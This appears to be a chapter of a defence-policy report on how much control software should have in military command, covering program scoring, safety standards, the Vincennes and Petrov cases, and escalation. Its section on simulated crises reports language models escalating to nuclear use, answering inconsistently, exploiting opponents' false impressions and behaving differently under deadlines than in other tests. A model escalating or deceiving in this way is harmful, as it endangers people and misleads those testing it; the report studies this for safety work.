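The calculation is easier one capability at a time. Each capability's weight is the sum of the problem's ratings on the characteristics that call for it. That weight is then multiplied by the program's rating for that capability.

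### Scoring the air attack plan

The master air attack plan sets out which aircraft will fly which missions over a 24-hour period, and where they will refuel. Two shifts of planners, working largely by hand, take 24 hours to write one. Walsh and colleagues compared two programs for the job, neither of which learns from data. The first, an integer program, treats the plan as a set of mathematical constraints and searches for the schedule with the highest total value. The second, a greedy heuristic, takes the missions in order of priority and assigns aircraft to each until none are left.

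| Capability | Weight for this plan | Integer program: rating | Points | Greedy heuristic: rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Data efficiency | 9 | 4 | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| Soundness | 5 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Optimality | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Robustness | 16 | 2 | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| Learning | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explainability | 8 | 3 | 24 | 4 | 32 |
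| Assuredness | 13 | 4 | 52 | 4 | 52 |
| **Total** | | | **176** | | **199** |

The heuristic wins by 23 points out of a possible 284 because it is faster and easier to explain, which outweighs its worse plans.

Walsh and colleagues also ran both programs on a test problem with 50 possible missions, 20 aircraft and four tankers. After two seconds, the heuristic had a plan within 17 per cent of the best possible value. The integer program overtook it after ten minutes and came within 2 per cent after ten hours.

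This result casts some doubt on the ranking. Planners who have 24 hours can wait ten minutes for a better plan. If the integer program had received a 4 for computational efficiency, for being fast enough for the job, it would have outscored the other program by 200 to 199. The low rating is fairer for a real campaign, because the search takes much longer as the number of aircraft grows, and fairer still for replanning in the middle of a mission. A combination of the two programs was more suitable than either alone. A headquarters could use the quick plan at once and replace it if the slower search finds a better one.

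AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, plays better than alpha-beta pruning, an older search method. Yet it scores only 33 for suitability, against 85 for the older method, because nobody can explain its moves or verify how it works. Walsh and colleagues defend this result by saying that their method is for real-world problems, where explanation and verification matter. That is reasonable, but it means the score measures how easily people can understand and check a program at least as much as how well the program performs.

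The ratings are also uncertain. Only one serving or retired officer rated each command process, so nobody knows whether another officer would have agreed. The panel shrank from 49 researchers to 25. A difference of 23 points is therefore weak evidence for one program over another, but the contrast between games and command is large enough to remain even if the ratings contain a good deal of error.

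### What newer models change

None of the ten systems RAND rated was a large language model. The closest was a recurrent neural network, an older type of learning program that also handles sequences. RAND's ratings would give it a score of 96 on the air attack plan.

Modern language models can attempt a new task after seeing few or no examples because they have learned from a vast amount of text. If this raises the data-efficiency rating from 1 to 4, the score rises to 123. A perfect rating for explainability would raise it to 155, although that is generous, since a model can write a convincing explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer. The total would still be below both older programs, and 100 of the 129 missing points are for robustness and assuredness. The civilian tests that Richard and colleagues reviewed give little reason to raise the robustness rating much, and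 their doubts about current testing methods apply to assuredness.

A newer model also leaves the ratings of the problem itself mostly unchanged. The enemy still hides his forces, the commander's goals may conflict, and a mistake can kill people. For nuclear retargeting (replanning strikes to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before launch), the weight on robustness rises from 16 to 25 and on assuredness from 13 to 18. The functions with the most at stake therefore depend most on the capabilities in which learning systems are weakest.

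Combining programs can also help. A language model could turn the commander's written guidance into priorities and constraints, which an integer program would then use to build the schedule. The integer program would never assign one aircraft to two places at once. However, if the language model misread the guidance, the integer program could still produce a valid schedule for the wrong priorities, so a person should check the priorities before the integer program runs.

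RAND's score helps a designer choose between programs, but to decide how much control the chosen program should have, the designer also needs to consider the worst it could do. The score adds up points for ten characteristics, and stakes are only one of them. Points for speed can therefore offset the fact that nobody can verify the program.

### Bringing in the worst outcome

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed criteria for choosing how much to automate each of their four stages, described earlier. The designer picks a provisional degree of automation, then checks how heavy a workload it leaves people, whether they still understand the situation, and whether they will trust the machine too much or lose skills they may need. If the design passes, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, and adjusts the degree again.

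It makes sense to consider the effects on people first, because even a reliable program can leave its supervisors unable to take over when it fails. The three researchers accepted high automation for gathering and analysing information if the software is reliable. They preferred less automation for decisions with serious consequences, except where a person would not have time to respond.

Most of the papers that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed also favour a moderate degree of automation, in which the machine acts after a person approves ("recommends" in this report's terms) or acts while a person has a limited time to intervene ("acts unless vetoed"). The review has not passed peer review, and it covers papers selected for their relevance to nuclear power stations, where no enemy is trying to deceive the control room.

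Even so, a nuclear power station shows why urgent cases need an exception. If a steam-generator tube breaks, the reactor will probably shut down automatically, and the operator shuts it down only if the automatic system fails. This works because a shutdown is nearly always the safe choice. Missile defence is equally urgent, but an interceptor could be fired at the wrong aircraft, so the case for automatic action is weaker.

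The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012, amended 2023), links control to harm more formally. It sorts software into five categories by how much control it has, and accidents into four classes by severity. Each combination has an index from 1 to 5, and a lower index means that more safety work is required.

| Control that the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
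|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: someone or something else must complete the command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it supplies information for a person's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the analysis of code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of design. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no specific safety work. The matrix allows every combination, but giving the software more control takes more work to justify.

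The definition of "autonomous" is useful for command systems because it depends on whether anyone can actually intervene. A missile battery may have a veto button, but if the crew needs thirty seconds to understand the screen and the software fires after ten, the software is autonomous in practice. The designer should then either produce the evidence required for an autonomous system or give the crew more time.

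The severity classes are much less suitable. "Catastrophic" begins at a single death or a loss of $10 million, so a fatal runway accident and an unintended nuclear war fall into the same class. The standard is also about accidents, and an unwise strike carried out exactly as ordered may not count as one. A designer of command systems needs at least one more class, for the loss of the force or an unintended war, and a rule that analysis alone can never justify autonomous control in that class.

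Machine-learning systems are also harder to inspect. Engineers can read hand-written code line by line, but a trained model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, and no line of code corresponds to a particular decision. The closest substitute for reading the code is evidence about the training data, together with tests across the full range of conditions in which the model is meant to operate. Walsh and colleagues cite the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, which warned in 2019 that researchers had not yet settled how best to test and verify such systems.

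They also found that developers tend to measure the wrong things. They examined 241 measures from 30 programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Soundness and optimality accounted for 62 per cent of the performance measures and robustness for 10 per cent, but the expert panel had ranked robustness as the most important capability and soundness and optimality as the least important.

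Britain's Ministry of Defence also scales its demands to risk. JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires approval from more senior people for riskier uses. This makes somebody answerable for accepting the risk, and the American matrix complements it by setting how much engineering work that person should expect to see.

### The five functions

A combined procedure for the air headquarters could have five steps:

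1. Break the function into its four stages, and choose software that suits the problem.
2. Assume that the software is wrong and that everyone follows it, and write down the worst result.
3. Compare the time available with the time a person needs to understand the case and decide.
4. Find the last moment at which someone could still undo the action.
5. Choose the highest degree of control at which a mistake is still recoverable. If people are too slow to act at all, compare the harm of a wrong action with the harm of doing nothing. Then check the job that remains for the staff.

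For the five functions, this gives the following results. They are judgements, because no trial has measured most of the entries.

| Function | Technical fit | Worst outcome | Time available | Can someone undo it? | Degree of machine control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor reports | Good for familiar objects, poor for new ones | A false label leads to an attack on civilians | Seconds to hours | Yes, until someone acts on the label | Act alone when ranking reports; recommend when a label could lead to an attack |
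| Scheduling airlift | Good: clear rules and plenty of data about one's own force | A badly loaded aircraft crashes, or a unit runs out of ammunition | Hours | Yes, until take-off | Act unless vetoed, but a person checks each load |
| Drafting courses of action | Fair: fast drafts, but unclear goals and little data about the enemy | The commander commits the force to a plan with a hidden flaw | Usually hours | Yes, until orders go out; less and less afterwards | Recommend |
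| Engaging incoming missiles | Good for flight paths, weaker for identification | A missile hits a city, or an interceptor hits an airliner | Seconds to minutes | No | Act alone within fixed limits; act unless vetoed when there is time |
| Approving a strike on another state | Poor: no reliable data on how the other government will respond | An unintended war | Usually hours | No | Inform |

How much control a machine may have depends on whether people can act fast enough, as well as on how bad the worst outcome could be. Machines get more control over missile defence than over drafting plans, although mistakes in missile defence are harder to undo, because people may be too slow to stop missiles without them.

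One function can also raise the requirements for another. A program that only ranks archived photographs might count as "influential" under the American standard. If the same program's labels go straight to a missile battery that fires without approval, the labelling is part of an autonomous system and needs index 1. A designer should therefore trace where each output goes before deciding how much control the program has, and repeat this whenever somebody connects a new system, because the program can become more dangerous without any change to its code.

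### Where designers would disagree

**Sorting reports.** The main disagreement is about whether software should discard the reports it ranks last. Designers short of staff will allow it, while more cautious ones will object that the software is then deciding what nobody sees. Suppose a headquarters receives 100,000 reports a day, the software discards 95,000, and 1 in 1,000 of those is important. The headquarters then loses 95 important reports a day. If analysts read a random sample of 500 discarded reports each day, they will find one such mistake every two days on average. Within a few weeks, this would show them that something is wrong, but it would not recover most of the lost reports. It would be better to keep all the reports so that staff can search them later, because the harm from a missed attack would far outweigh the expense of storage.

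**Scheduling airlift.** Some designers would let the software act alone, because most late deliveries do little harm and a veto that staff almost never use wastes their time. Others would require approval for every change, since a unit that runs out of ammunition may not survive. A sensible compromise is to let the software move spare tyres without approval but require a logistics officer to approve any delay to ammunition or medical supplies. This works only if the cargo records are right, which is one reason to keep the loadmaster's check. Another is that the check stops a scheduling mistake from causing a crash.

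**Drafting courses of action.** A designer could cite DASH 3 to justify having software draft every plan, or could have the staff write the plan and the software look for flaws. The second arrangement is slower but gives planners practice, which counts in its favour under the criteria of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The choice probably depends on the time available. With six hours, a staff can write its own plan and then compare it with the machine's, which also gives the commander an option that did not start from the software's assumptions. If there are only ten minutes, the machine's draft may be the only complete plan.

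**Engaging missiles.** Nearly everyone would accept automatic fire against a volley that leaves no time for approval, but designers would disagree about the limits. One designer might let the battery fire without approval only at fast, steeply descending objects outside civilian air corridors. This would protect most airliners, but an enemy who learned the rule could send slow cruise missiles along those corridors. Another might allow automatic fire at anything that fails to identify itself, which would stop more missiles but endanger friendly aircraft with broken transponders. The right limit depends on who is flying in the area that day, so the commander should be able to tighten it. Switching between the two settings in battle needs its own rule.

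**Approving a strike on another state.** "Inform" is the most restrictive entry in the table. It lets the software estimate damage and civilian casualties but leaves the commander to weigh the consequences. A recommendation would also contain a judgement about how the other government will react, for which there is very little data. A designer could still argue for "recommend", because the estimates are already close to advice. Another option is to let the software object to a strike but never propose one, since a false objection would usually take an hour to check, while a false proposal could contribute to a war.

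The American standard would class software that only informs this decision as "influential", which gives it index 3 even when the outcome could be catastrophic. The software that fires interceptors would have index 1. The standard therefore requires less analysis of a program that could help start a war than of one that could shoot down an airliner, on the assumption that people will catch the first program's mistakes. A designer who doubts this assumption should require the work for index 1 in both cases.

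## Should strategic decisions be kept for people?

The sorting procedure gave software less control over approving a strike on another state than over anything else in the air headquarters. Simpson and colleagues reach a similar answer for strategic decisions in general, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Strategic decisions are complex, whereas many other command functions are only complicated.
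2. Rare cases, above all the outbreak of a war, matter most in strategic decisions.
3. Machine-learning models are weakest on rare cases.
4. Machines should therefore take over complicated functions in which a surprise can do little harm, and people should keep the strategic decisions.

Simpson and colleagues do not define "complicated" and "complex", but a complicated problem usually means one with many parts that follow stable rules. Matching 200 transport aircraft to 60 airfields is complicated. A great many schedules are possible, but an aircraft's range does not depend on the route the staff plan for it. In a complex problem, the parts react to one another and to the decision itself. If a coalition moves its bombers forward, the enemy may mobilise, a neutral neighbour may close its airspace, and the bombers may end up in the wrong place. Engineers can test a scheduling program on thousands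 of past deliveries, but they cannot test a decision to move bombers in the same way, because a crisis cannot be rerun without the move.

The case for keeping strategic decisions for people also depends on people handling rare cases better than software does, and most of the disagreement about strategic decisions is over this premise. Simpson and colleagues do not defend it. They concede that a human commander faces similar trouble when something new happens, and they end by calling for people and machines to work together.

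### The fragility spectrum

Simpson and colleagues place command work on a "fragility spectrum" by how much harm a failure could do. Sense-making is at the low end. Decisions come next, from the tactical level (a single engagement) through the operational level (a campaign) to the strategic level (the war as a whole), with decisions for the entire theatre at the high end. Following Taleb, they prefer many small systems with modest consequences to one whose output matters enormously.

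They also describe how a headquarters might drift along the spectrum. Automating a complicated function makes the headquarters more responsive, which encourages it to automate the next one. Each further function depends more on context and judgement, and the headquarters relies more on the model matching the world. Ordinary performance keeps improving until a rare event exposes the mismatch, so a staff that watches only its average response time would get no warning.

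The spectrum is a reasonable first guide, but it ranks functions by their level of command, and harm that begins at one level can spread to others. Simpson and colleagues do not say how a designer should place a tactical function whose effects could reach the strategic level.

### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, instead split a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, such as what a radar track probably is, and "judgment" to mean specifying how good or bad each outcome would be. They argue that machine learning makes judgment more valuable by making prediction easier, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

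The break-even calculation from earlier shows the difference. If a justified strike gains *g* and a mistaken one loses *L*, striking is better than waiting when the probability *p* that the strike is justified satisfies

*p* > *L* / (*g* + *L*)

The model estimates *p*, the probability that the target is a real threat, but somebody has to choose *g*, the value of a justified strike, and *L*, the harm of a mistaken one. Suppose two allied governments receive the same forecast of a 95 per cent chance that a launcher is about to fire. One considers a mistaken strike 5 times as bad as a justified one is good, which puts its threshold for striking at 83 per cent, so it should strike. The other considers it 50 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 98 per cent, so it should wait. The governments disagree about what they value, and a more accurate forecast would not show which of them is right.

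People can sometimes settle the payoffs in advance. For example, a commander can decide once that protecting a city from missiles is worth a certain risk to aircraft, and software can apply that judgment to every volley. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore favour automation where data is plentiful and the payoffs are easy to specify. The five functions of the air headquarters fit their scheme roughly as follows.

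| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs easy to specify** | Automation has the advantage: scheduling airlift | Automation is risky: identifying targets for missile defence |
| **Payoffs hard to specify** | People and machines work together: sorting reports, drafting courses of action | People have the advantage: approving a strike on another state |

Drafting courses of action does not fit the scheme neatly, because data about the enemy is scarce. The scheme also leaves out how little time there is to respond, which is the main reason to automate missile defence despite the risk.

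Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy to respond by changing the problem. If software becomes good at finding tanks, the enemy may attack the alliance's cohesion with disinformation, or fight in ways that make every strike politically controversial. They also expect junior personnel to need more judgment, and borrow the American general Charles Krulak's phrase "the strategic corporal" for a low-ranking soldier whose actions can have political effects. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, is more optimistic about prediction and expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasting. But he doubts it will end strategic surprise, because the necessary data is often missing, classified, corrupted or faked.

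### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Defending a ship against an approaching aircraft is a plainly tactical decision, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of defence had to answer for it, and Iran's government, already close to war with the United States, had to decide how to respond. The ship's crew could not have counted on Iran holding back, as it did.

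The ship's Aegis system combined radar, computers and weapons. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), its sensor data was accurate. The crew made several mistakes in using it:

- **The identification.** Shortly after take-off, an operator picked up a military identification signal and announced an F-14 fighter. The signal may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force shared with airlines. The operator's equipment did not automatically follow the airliner, so it may still have been pointing at the airfield.
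- **The altitude.** A petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while his own display showed it climbing steadily.
- **The missing check.** The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed the report on without looking at the display in front of him.

Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced that an attack is under way may reject information that does not fit. The crew had heard warnings of an attack that weekend and were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire.

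The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. Both men belonged to the chain of command that had sent the ship, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible, so their defence of the captain deserves some caution. The finding about the data is more reliable because it came from the ship's own recordings.

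The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to look back and forth between displays. A simple program could have compared successive altitudes and displayed "climbing" in large letters, which would have removed one of the errors. Crowe recommended something close to this. But Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and a program told to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached from a military airfield and ignored warnings would probably have fired too. The case supports giving machines more of the analysis, but does little to support letting them make the decision.

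It also makes the second premise less useful for separating strategic decisions from others, because the rare case mattered enormously in a tactical decision. A designer who allocated functions by level of command alone would have treated this decision as safer than it was.

### Petrov and the five missiles

The usual example of human judgment averting disaster comes from 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when satellites reported an American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a tense period in which the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov decided that the alarm was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

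Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and radar had not confirmed any of them. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system's programs. He therefore knew a good deal about how the system could fail, which an ordinary watch officer might not.

Petrov's decision shows that a person can correctly reject a machine's high-confidence warning in a situation that its designers had not foreseen, but it is weak evidence of how often people would do so. Suppose that officers would reject such a false alarm nine times out of ten under one theory, and only half the time under another. Petrov's decision is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely under the first theory, so it multiplies the odds of that theory relative to the other by 1.8. It would take four such decisions in a row to raise those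 odds tenfold. The sample is also biased, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it.

Petrov's bunker also had at least three levels of assessment above it, ending with the General Staff, and some of them would very likely have recognised the error. Specialists on Soviet forces think the most drastic response would have been a preliminary command, with no launch unless sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

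Engineers could now program a warning system to apply both of Petrov's reasons, by distrusting small attacks and waiting for radar. They did modify the Soviet system to filter out the kind of reflections that caused the false alarm. But a person had to think of those reasons first. People may therefore be most useful the first time a situation arises, and software after that, although the Vincennes shows that people can also fail the first time.

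The case for keeping a decision with people depends more on whether they can safely wait for more evidence than on whether the decision is called strategic. Petrov had about ten minutes and could wait for another sensor, whereas the captain of the Vincennes thought that waiting might lose him his ship. The case is strongest when nobody can say in advance how much each outcome is worth, when waiting would do much less harm than a mistake, and when people have independent evidence to check. Most theatre-level decisions to start or widen a war meet the first two conditions, but whether they meet the third depends on how the headquarters is set up.

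### Language models in simulated crises

When Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020, few people expected a machine to produce a judgment on whether to threaten nuclear war. Language models now do so when prompted, and researchers have mostly used wargames to study what payoffs their answers imply.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), the first widely cited experiment, had five models play the governments of eight invented nations. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some started arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the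 framing of the scenario. The comparison with people is rare and valuable, but the models are now several generations old.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) challenged the pessimistic reading of the earlier wargames. It repeated that kind of wargame with two simple, non-technical interventions and found much less escalation. This suggests that part of the problem lies in how people set the models up, so users who rush the setup may not see the same improvement.

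*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed recent games. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. For each model, the table gives the share of games in which it reached each of four thresholds.

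| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and only in one game. To represent accidents, a rule occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one. This rule took GPT-5.2 to strategic nuclear war twice, though GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions. The models de-escalated only by reducing the violence, and never used any of the eight options for making concessions.

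GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. With one, it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use every time and won 75 per cent of its games. A tester who had seen only games without deadlines could have judged it safe. But 12 games had deadlines and 9 did not, and only particular scenarios included them, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

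The design may also have encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity would not come again, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for taking risks. A model that escalated may have been playing its assigned role well. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but no group of people played the same game for comparison.

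*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample and a much simpler task. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 multiple-choice questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and actual use stayed below 2 per cent for every model.

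The inconsistency is more worrying than the averages. All five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The country also mattered. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference could be sensible, since countries have different doctrines, and models sometimes cited them. But doctrine doesn't explain why a model's answer to the same question about the same country changes between runs. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

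A consistent model isn't necessarily restrained, though. Of the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses, while choosing no escalation at all in 58 per cent. Taking the most common of many answers would therefore make the recommendation more consistent but not better.

These experiments can show that a model's advice depends on things that should not affect it, and one good demonstration is enough to rule out relying on a single answer. They cannot measure how often a real headquarters would escalate, because nobody dies in a simulation, the options are fixed, and a multiple-choice question leaves out private messages, consultations with allies and requests for more information. A real system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools. Most importantly for comparing models with people, Jensen and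 colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, and experts may disagree a good deal too. The evidence is a good reason not to let current models make strategic choices, but it does not measure how much better people are.

### When both sides automate

Two forces could escalate against each other even if each side's software worked as designed. NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which starts with an unintended act, from inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act provokes the other side more than intended. Automation could connect the two if, for example, a drone strayed across a border by accident, the other side's software responded with a warning shot, as designed, and the first side's software classified the shot as an attack.

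A simplified model shows when such an exchange grows. Suppose each side answers the other's last action with one that is *r* times as forceful, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two sides' values. If the first action has force *F*₀, then after *n* rounds, in which each side has responded once, the force is

*F*ₙ = *F*₀ × (*r*₁ × *r*₂)ⁿ

| First side's response | Second side's response | Force after 12 rounds |
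|---|---|---|
| 10% stronger | 10% stronger | about 10 times the original |
| 10% stronger | 10% weaker | about nine-tenths of the original |
| 10% weaker | 10% weaker | about a twelfth of the original |

A response 10 per cent stronger than the provocation could look moderate in a test of one side's software. But the danger depends on the product of the two sides' values, which neither designer knows. Speed does not appear in the formula, but it determines how long people have to intervene. If a round takes 30 seconds, the tenfold increase takes six minutes. If two cabinets each need an hour to respond, it takes a day, and somebody may telephone the other side in that time. This concern is known as "flash war", after the flash crashes in financial markets. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* includes it in a survey of the claims about AI and deterrence.

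The formula only illustrates the mechanism, because real escalation is not a single number. RAND tested the idea in a wargame with human players, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). Players changed how autonomous their forces were to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. One game can't establish how likely this is, but it shows that experienced people can escalate unintentionally by making choices that seem reasonable to them at the time.

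Wong and colleagues conclude that deterrence used to be about people understanding other people, but that now a commander must also predict the enemy's software, that software must interpret the commander's actions, and the two sides' programs must interpret each other. For example, if a commander grounds his aircraft for an hour to show that he wants to talk, a foreign minister might recognise the gesture, but a program trained to look for weakness might classify it as a chance to attack.

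Payne tested something similar with an accident rule. Only the model that suffered an accident was told about it, while its opponent was shown just the more violent action. Some models then tried to exploit the false impression this gave. Nuclear threats rarely calmed things down either, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions.

A designer can make the exchange more stable by building restraint into one side. In the formula, if the enemy's responses are 20 per cent stronger than what provokes them, the sequence shrinks as long as one's own responses stay below 83 per cent of the last provocation. But opponents can exploit restraint. In Payne's games without deadlines, they learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and escalated against it. It might be better to let software defend against incoming weapons immediately, since shooting down a missile does not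 require hitting the other side's territory, and to leave retaliation to people. Each further step in the escalation would then need a human decision. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, adds that combat too fast for people could make a war harder to end, which is another reason to keep retaliation at a pace that leaders can follow.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

Nuclear use is the only strategic decision on which most of the governments concerned have taken a public position. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of it: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024.

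These statements are useful, but they cover a small part of the command system. A government can keep its promise to leave the decision with its leader while software detects the attack, estimates its size and ranks the responses. Of the four stages, the promises restrict machine control over choosing but hardly cover gathering and analysing, where the false alarm of 1983 arose. They also do not cover a conventional strike that happens to hit an early-warning radar or a nuclear command post, which the other side could mistake for the start of a nuclear attack.

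Checking compliance would be very difficult. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a setting that allows software to act alone may be a single line in a configuration file, which its owner could change during a crisis. A useful next step would be for governments to agree that a person must check any warning of a nuclear attack against a second, independent sensor before it reaches a leader. Outsiders could not fully verify that either, but each state would have its own reasons to comply, because a false alarm endangers the country that believes it as well as the supposed attacker.

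## When should control pass between people and machines during a battle?

The degrees of control chosen for the air headquarters suit some conditions better than others. On a quiet morning, an officer can study each radar track and approve each shot. By noon, the same officer may have forty tracks to watch, half the staff in a shelter and no link to the neighbouring batteries. A fixed allocation that requires the officer's approval lets missiles through at noon, while one that lets the software fire alone puts airliners at risk all morning for very little benefit.

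Simpson and colleagues therefore doubt that a static allocation can work in war. An adaptive allocation needs an allocation logic, the rule that triggers each change. Abbass traces adaptive allocation to the early 1960s and says that a US Air Force project on cockpit automation made it popular in the 1970s.

### Three kinds of trigger

Abbass takes three allocation logics from Rouse. Under one of them, critical-event logic, control passes when a particular event occurs. For example, a missile-defence battery might switch to automatic fire when ten inbound missiles appear at once. Somebody has to list the events in advance, and the rule fails if an event is not on the list or if the sensors miss it or report it falsely. The threshold is also fixed, so if nine missiles appeared, the crew would still have to approve every shot, even if nine were already too many for them.

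A system that uses measurement-based logic continuously tracks some state, usually a person's workload, and may pass control in either direction at any time. The data can come from electrodes on the scalp, heart rate, eye movements or voice. These signals show strain rather than performance. An officer who hasn't noticed an attack, for example, may be performing badly but show little strain. Asking people how busy they are requires no sensors but interrupts them. Abbass warns that measurements which interfere with the task can cause more allocation errors.

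Modelling-based logic predicts workload from a model of human performance, so control can pass before anyone is overloaded. The model needs records of how people perform under many workloads. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), which studies how many cases a program should refer to a person, notes that even finding the best constant workload for real people would take many samples. Records from exercises may not show how a crew performs under bombardment. The predictions are also hard to check, because if the software takes over early and the crew copes, nobody learns whether the crew would have coped without it.

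For strategic decisions, Simpson and colleagues prefer critical-event logic, which would divide control between people and machines according to how much the headquarters needs a fast response and how severe a failure would be. They treat this division as part of the commander's concept, so it must follow from the commander's intent and the nation's aims, and they suggest using wargames to develop the scenarios. They do not compare the three logics in detail, but their preference makes sense. Overload is a reason to add staff or postpone the decision, because it does not make software any better at judging whether to strike another state. A confirmed missile launch, by contrast, changes what is at stake, and a commander can discuss the response with ministers beforehand.

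The drawback is that the list may omit the most important event because nobody thought of it. One remedy is to let people, but not software, change the division of control for reasons that aren't on the list.

### Who proposes, who authorises and who can reverse

Abbass uses "allocation agent" for the person or program that works out when the division of work should change, and treats authority to approve the change as a separate matter. The power to reverse it should also be treated separately. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) sorts transfers into four types by who starts them and which way control moves. A crew that hands over work because it is busy chooses the moment, but it has no such choice when work suddenly arrives from the software.

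According to Abbass, who authorises a change should depend on how much time there is, whether the person or machine has the skill to judge, and how severe the consequences could be. He also quotes Inagaki, who would let automation act for safety without an explicit order, provided the operators clearly understand when it will do so and what it will do. A reasonable arrangement for the air headquarters might look like this.

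| Function | Who may propose a change | Who authorises it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor reports | Software, when a backlog builds up | Watch officer | Any analyst, for the reports they handle |
| Scheduling airlift | Software or planners | Head of airlift | Head of airlift; a loadmaster can hold one aircraft |
| Drafting courses of action | Planners, when time is short | Chief of plans | Commander |
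| Engaging incoming missiles | Software, when the volley passes a set size | Commander, who approves the rule in advance | Battery crew, at once |
| Approving a strike on another state | Nobody: people keep the decision | Nobody | Does not arise |

Taking back control can be risky. A crew that cancels automatic fire in the middle of a volley may let through missiles that the software would have stopped. It helps to give the crew separate controls for holding fire on a single track and for ending automatic fire altogether.

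### Choosing the mode in advance: Aegis and Patriot

Air defence has used adaptive allocation for decades, through operating modes. The US Navy's fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes the combat system that the Vincennes carried, which is designed to run "from detection to kill" and can track more than 100 targets. Montgomery's *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, explains how a crew controls the system.

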